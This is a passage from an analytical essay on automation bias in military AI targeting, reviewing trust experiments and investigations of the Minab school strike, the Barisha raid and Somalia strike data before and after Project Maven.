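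Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that aversion is the more common fault. Their own counts make this hard to accept. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, which must be nearly all of them. The advice would have been correct in about 260 of these and, even if the cadets had been guessing, would have contradicted their first answer in only about 130. Yet the paper counts 229 rejections. Many of these were probably rounds in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer, so the 45 per cent figure isn't a usable measure of distrust. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because abandoning a right answer for a wrong one is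 a mistake by any definition.

The reason the cadets did better is less certain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as explanations but say they cannot prove them. The cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They may also have tried harder. The comparison group scored close to chance in practice rounds, even though these had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, which suggests some members weren't paying much attention.

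Neither version of the experiment tested whether people overlook things that the software has missed. Every round showed an aircraft and asked about it.

### Serving soldiers and senior officers

Few cadets have ever approved a target. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to the real job. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. The study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and no support for the common fear of automation bias.

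This is the best evidence here against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the screen shows. Some of the caution was probably justified, since under the threshold formula a reviewer should demand a higher probability when a false alarm could kill more bystanders. But rejecting more recommendations improves precision only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the false alarms than of the real targets. Suppose a suspicious reviewer discards 30 per cent of the 1,089 alarms in the invented launcher search regardless of what they show. The list shrinks to 63 launchers and about 700 empty tiles, and its precision is still 8 per cent. The careful reviewer in the same example raised precision to 46 per cent by distinguishing launchers from empty tiles.

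Other simulations of lethal decisions have produced mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a difficult visual task, with advice from a humanlike robot. The researchers were concerned about too much trust. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. A study from the Australian Army Research Centre recorded what participants did in realistic simulations, instead of asking them what they would do, and found that people might not always take an AI tool's data into account. The researchers called for tighter controls and used a choice experiment followed by a questionnaire in a follow-up study.

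These results need not conflict, because a person can ignore one tool and follow another too readily, depending on the task, the stakes and what the tool displays. An experiment with one interface therefore may not predict behaviour with another.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

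Higher precision raised average trust, from 0.59 for systems with moderate precision to 0.70 for those with the highest. The officers also trusted AI more when it kept some human control and when international rules governed it. Trusting a system more because someone supervises it is reasonable only if the supervisor catches its errors, which the survey did not test. Lushenko (2024) wrote in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines, so general doubts can coexist with fairly high ratings for particular systems.

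In the survey, officers trusted AI slightly more for intelligence collection than for strikes. The gap was 0.07, or less than a third of a point on the original five-point scale. If officers behave as they answered, those who are comfortable with a system that sorts images will be nearly as comfortable when it proposes targets.

A direct test of whether trust carries over from easy images to hard ones would need two groups. The first would review easy images, such as airliners on a runway, with a detector that is almost always right about them. The second would review the same images without the detector. Both groups would then use the detector on hard images, such as trucks under trees, where it is often wrong. If the first group accepted more of the wrong answers, trust would have carried over. The aircraft experiments had easier rounds followed by harder ones, but the advice was as likely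 to be wrong in the easy rounds as in the hard ones, so participants had no chance to get used to a reliable adviser.

### When the machine is usually right

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. No office would keep a tool with that error rate, and reviewers in the field should see errors far less often.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. After a long run of empty images, a searcher gives up sooner on each one and needs stronger evidence before reporting a target. In the invented launcher search, 11 of every 12 alarms were false. If that made a reviewer throw out 30 per cent of the real launchers instead of 5 per cent, 63 would remain after the review instead of 86.

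Marcum and colleagues' search for Chinese missile sites was a real-world task of this kind, and one of the novices rejected four real sites. The study did not compare the results with those from a list on which real sites were common, so these misses might have had another cause. The novices had no trouble disagreeing with the software, though, because they could see that most of the list was wrong.

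Someone who approves nominated targets is in the reverse position. Most of what appears on the screen should be correct, and the reviewer is looking for the machine's rare mistakes. A better tool makes these mistakes rarer and therefore easier to miss. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

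The effect can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a tool gets 10 targets in 100 wrong, and an alert reviewer catches eight of them, so two get through. Engineers then reduce the errors to three in 100, but the reviewer has grown used to the tool being right and catches only one error in five. Now 2.4 wrong targets in 100 get through, slightly more than before, even though the software makes less than a third as many errors.

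Katrina Manson's account of the sceptical army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" fits this pattern. According to GZERO Media, Manson believes that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to check. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) discusses how decision support shapes people's responses to recommendations separately from how it increases the scale and speed of attacks. In Manson's account the two are hard to separate, because more targets leave less time to check each one.

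But the story is second-hand testimony, and nobody has said how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If the system was right 99 times in 100, he could have accepted everything and would have looked much like a careful reviewer for days at a time. To tell the difference, someone would have to give him targets known to be wrong and count how many he accepted.

### Remedies

A promising remedy is to have reviewers record what an unmarked image shows before they see the software's label. Both aircraft experiments had every participant do this and even reminded them of their first answer, so the experiments can't show how much it helps. They may also understate automation bias in an ordinary office, where the software's box is on the screen from the start. Judging first would take too long when sifting thousands of tiles, but it looks practical for the far fewer targets that reach an approver.

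Telling reviewers how reliable a tool is helps only if they use the information and it is true. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing. For the comparison group, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An analyst who gives more weight to high confidence scores would be misled in the same way by a detector like the Air Force's missile program, which gave a confidence of 90 per cent but was right about a quarter of the time.

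Explanations have a mixed record. In *Black Box Warfare*, they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Lower aversion helps when the recommendation is right, but a plausible explanation for a wrong one may lead a reviewer to dismiss a justified doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025) suggesting that designs work best when they make people engage critically and verify the output independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A second image from another sensor would therefore probably help an approver more than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

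The aircraft experiments cannot show how much giving reviewers more time would help. The harder rounds differed in both the seconds allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could explain why people deferred more. A clean test would show the same images to one group for seven seconds and to another for a minute. Extra time is also of little use when reviewers have nothing to check. The targeter in Manson's story could have studied each recommendation for ten minutes without learning why the system had made it.

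An office can also slip known errors into the queue. If it adds 50 wrong nominations over a month and its targeters accept 20, it can estimate that they let through about 40 per cent of errors like these, with a margin of roughly 28 to 54 per cent. Adding errors also makes mistakes less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. The added errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because only the most careless reviewer would accept an obvious one, such as a tractor in an open field labelled as a tank. The office also needs a reliable way to remove all the added errors before the list reaches anyone who can order a strike.

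## Investigations of strikes prepared with machine assistance

Investigators of a mistaken strike start with the damage and work back through people, databases and software to find where the error began. They can trace a single error through to the strike, which no benchmark or laboratory test does. But they look mainly at strikes that went wrong, so their findings can't show how often software contributes to mistakes. Outside investigators also depend on anonymous officials and on what an armed force chooses to release.

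The best-documented case is the American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Most of what the public knows about its causes comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Semafor, CNN and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeated these accounts, and some officials may have talked to more than one newsroom, so there are far fewer independent sources than articles.

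### A school with a military label

In satellite images from 2013, the Minab school building stood in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that also dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016.

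The signs that the site was a school became clearer over time. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's report.

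The American record still described a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main database of potential targets, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this tool had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. An automated replacement for MIDB is years behind schedule. The problem predates the current software, since some American target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

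The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that figure is right, the images date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, so the planners' own images may have shown a school. Newer images might not have helped unless someone examined them closely. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the IRGC site was more than ten years old. Both figures could be correct, because an office can attach a newer image to an older classification.

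In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the demand shortened the time for finalising them. Analysts hurried to update records on thousands of targets. Antena 3 reports that they began with those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and that many records of fixed sites were still out of date when the bombing began. Starting with the most dangerous targets made military sense, because a mobile launcher's recorded position can be wrong within hours, but the record of a fixed site can also become wrong if the building's use changes, for example if it becomes a school.

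Two further checks might have caught the error, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, and a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started it. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm unit had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from the unit checked the site before the strike, according to Focus' *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's findings.

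The missiles hit during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45. According to the legal and security journal Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room. The journal reports three hits on the compound, whereas officials cited by Bloomberg described two Tomahawk cruise missiles that struck the building and its grounds.

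Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Reuters (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that 150 students died. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165 civilians. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* attributes its total to the Iranian authorities and says that 168 of the dead were schoolgirls. Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN, counted 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in all, the same number that other reports give for children alone.

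### Why the school stayed on the list

Many people at first blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026), Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists over many years. They said these analysts had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before the strike would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone asked. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

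Later reporting partly supports this account. People failed to update the database, but at least one analyst had noticed the changes. CNN reported that a surveillance tool had also detected them, though this may refer to the 2019 note. The analyst's finding had no route into the target database, and a machine comparison would have needed one.

With such a route, a comparison might well have been worthwhile, even though working bases also build walls and sheds. As an invented example, suppose a target list contains 2,000 fixed sites, ten of which have become civilian, and the software flags nine of those ten and 15 per cent of the others. Analysts would receive about 308 alarms, only 3 per cent of them relevant. If each check took ten minutes, five people could finish in about ten hours. That is little work for removing nine civilian sites from the list, if commanders allow the time. Nobody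 has published a test of such software on real target lists.

An internet search could have been even simpler. The school had a website, and Reuters reports that archived copies placed it next to the IRGC compound. A scan of Iranian business listings also turned up the school. But monitoring software set to find posts about troops and weapons would probably have ignored a school's page. Someone would have had to start with the target's location and look up what else was there. Targeting experts have suggested automating this step by checking targets against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. Such checks would also raise false alarms, because listings can also be out of date and a clinic or school may be next to a genuine target without being part of it.

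CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that information was years old and needed rechecking, and a senior officer had to approve such a target before it could be added to the list. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason.

A warning about old information is much less specific than a warning about a school. Many records behind the opening targets were more than ten years old, so the same message presumably appeared for many sites. Commanders could tell from it that part of the list was unreliable, but not which entries were wrong. They could have delayed the flagged targets or ordered a fresh review, and any commander who did neither accepted an unknown number of errors.

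The Hindustan Times reports that Bloomberg's sources described a different failure, in which some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This is a form of automation bias. Suppose one record in ten is badly out of date. A record without a flag would have about a 1 per cent chance of being out of date if Maven checked for such records and caught 90 per cent of them, but a 10 per cent chance if it did not check. The user would see no flag in either case.

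These two accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN reported that commanders ignored warnings that appeared, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on warnings that never came. The platform in CNN's report may not have been Maven, or the commanders who saw the warnings may not have passed them on to the staff. Maven might also have displayed the age of a record without checking whether another source contradicted it. The published reports do not show which explanation is right.

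Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but no published finding contradicts it. If the contract did not require Maven to detect outdated intelligence, the software could have worked as specified while its users misunderstood what it checked. It is not publicly known whether the company's training or the design of the screen encouraged any such misunderstanding.

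After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to remove it from the list. A source told Bloomberg that the tools were a way to catch what human reviewers may have missed. Their existence suggests that Palantir thought such checks were feasible. They might still have missed the problem at Minab, because the 2019 note was in an unconnected system and software can't compare records it has no access to. The reports give no error rate for the new tools. Staff who relied on Maven for checks it did not make could easily rely too much on these tools as well.

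An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the main problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it uses AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar view from former officials, who said the systems largely performed as programmed but people may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Such software can contribute to a mistake even when it works correctly, because it leaves reviewers less time for each target.

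### What the software is known to have done

No published finding shows that a vision model misidentified the school. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the IRGC complex would have been a deliberate target, one that people had selected in advance from intelligence and imagery. It had probably been on Central Command's list for years, so an object detector was not needed to find it. Zee News reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack.

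The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". The summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. It shows how an automated summary can combine true elements, here an AI system and a mistaken strike, into a causal claim that nobody has demonstrated.

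Less is known about the language model in Maven. Military Times reports that the platform used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. There is no public evidence that Claude ranked the Minab site or described it as a military facility, but if it did either, it could have made an old mistake look recently checked. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, attribute the coordinates to Central Command, which worked from outdated information. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

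Confirming that Maven was used at Minab would not establish that it caused the error. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary critical of the system, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Its use would therefore hardly distinguish this strike from the others. To assess Maven's contribution, investigators would need to know what it displayed about the site, who saw that information, and what they would have done without it.

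The evidence from Minab best supports the stored label among the four routes by which errors from routine work can reach decisions about force. The site's military label was probably correct when someone entered it, then became wrong when the site changed. Planners received a facility's name and coordinates without a reliable sign that the building's use had changed. A person seems to have made the label, so this route does not require a mistake by a vision model. More accurate object detection would not have solved the problem unless it led someone to correct the record.

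The case also gives some support to the idea that misplaced trust leads to errors. Maven users may have seen it handle other tasks well and assumed that it would check old intelligence too. But the officials' published remarks do not explain why users expected this, and they could also have simply misunderstood the product. The accounts do not show that anyone reused the old label as training data for software, although repeated reviews may have made it look confirmed. They also do not mention a detection threshold carried over from sorting work.

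### The Pentagon's unreleased report

On 7 March President Trump said, without providing evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting a site next to the school, ProPublica reports. A preliminary US assessment found that the United States was at fault, and the military then opened a formal investigation. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN argues in its article, republished by the local broadcaster KEYT, that a more thorough analysis would probably have helped the military, given the wider gaps in its targeting database.

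Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still under way. The elections took place on 3 November, and by late November there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

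By mid-October, Congress had not required the release of the final report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of reports on Minab and other cases of civilian harm, and negotiators were still working on a final text. Under the House wording, the Pentagon could delay submission for as long as it described the investigation as unfinished. Giving the report to the committee would also not guarantee its publication.

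A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. This finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how much of the failure came from the database, the software, the commanders or the shortage of time.

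### The vehicle at Barisha

The dispute over Minab is about why nobody corrected an old record. A 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha raises a different problem, because the software reportedly detected a vehicle that was really there. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

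Shabibi connects this to the attack on Barakat, a farm labourer whose friends were driving him home from an olive press. They were about 300 metres from the raid. Barakat told NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. He lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

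*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project. The published account does not include the detector's output, its confidence score or the information the commander had from other sources. Without them, readers cannot tell whether he treated the detection as sufficient reason to attack or as one clue among several. Barakat's testimony is direct evidence of what happened to the people in the vehicle, but he could not have known how the Americans had found it.

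If the account is right, a benchmark would count the vehicle as a correct detection, and as a case in which software had better recall than people. But the detection could not show whether the men inside were fighters. The commander may have thought that a vehicle near the raid carried reinforcements or people trying to escape. How accurate that guess was would depend on the base rate, meaning the share of vehicles on the local roads at that hour that belonged to fighters.

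Finding more objects can therefore increase civilian harm when the next step can't distinguish civilians from fighters. If Maven had also missed the vehicle, the attack might not have happened. But better detection can also protect people, for example by revealing a family near a target before a strike. The effect depends on how commanders use the detection, so one incident can't show whether Maven made raids safer or more dangerous.

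The Barisha case gives at most partial support to two of the routes. If the detector used a low threshold chosen for surveillance and the commander acted directly on its output, then a setting meant for routine work was used for a strike, but nobody has disclosed the threshold. The commander may also have trusted Maven because it had performed well before, but the account contains no evidence of his reasons. The stored-label route does not fit, since the detection was new and nothing suggests that an earlier error had been fed back into the system.

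### Somalia before and after Maven

Data on many strikes avoid some of the problems of relying on a single incident. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Manson reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, so the group could compare the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The counts and proportions below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article. The third row is calculated by dividing deaths by strikes.

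| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

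Before 2017, US forces generally needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened these requirements and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more.

Looser rules alone can produce the pattern in the table. Suppose commanders consider 100 strikes that each have a 5 per cent chance of harming civilians and another 100 that each have a 20 per cent chance. Under a strict rule they carry out only the first group, and about five strikes harm civilians. Under a looser rule they carry out all 200, and about 25 do. The number of strikes doubles and the share that harm civilians rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, even though the intelligence and the software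 are the same.

Maven might have contributed as well. It was meant partly to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it would be expected to increase the number of strikes if it worked as intended. If it made identification worse, it could also have raised the number of deaths per strike. But looser rules would be expected to have similar effects at nearly the same time, and the two totals can't separate them. Monthly counts would help a little, because if strikes rose sharply after the rules changed but before December 2017, Maven could not explain that part of the increase.

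The software also did not necessarily play a part in every strike after it arrived. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. The sources disagree about how well its training suited the country. Shabibi writes that the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, while Shanahan attributed the early difficulties to training on video from the Middle East. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 153 strikes as Maven strikes or to assume that every unit had the same version.

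Airwars' figures are also minimum counts of reported harm. Monitors may never learn of some deaths in remote areas, and local reporting may have improved or worsened between the two periods, which could make the difference look larger or smaller than it was. The figures are still evidence that documented civilian harm increased while Maven was entering service, so it is difficult to claim without further data that the software made strikes safer.

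Palantir disputes the implied criticism. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi replies that there is no evidence that introducing it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali totals can't measure Maven's effect in either direction. They also can't test any of the four routes, because they contain no information about the thresholds, labels or earlier experience behind individual strikes.

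For a better comparison, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. They could then compare similar strikes with and without it, under the same rules and in the same months. They would still have to allow for commanders using Maven more often in difficult cases, which could make it look more dangerous than it is.

The United States may have no record of which of its strikes used AI. The number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, according to Shabibi, but in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson said that the United States had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. That investigation concerned a strike that the military later accepted had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts that a US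 official had spoken publicly about using computer vision to identify possible threats. If the spokesperson was right, even analysts with access to classified files could not use them to determine whether strikes that used the software killed more civilians than strikes that did not.
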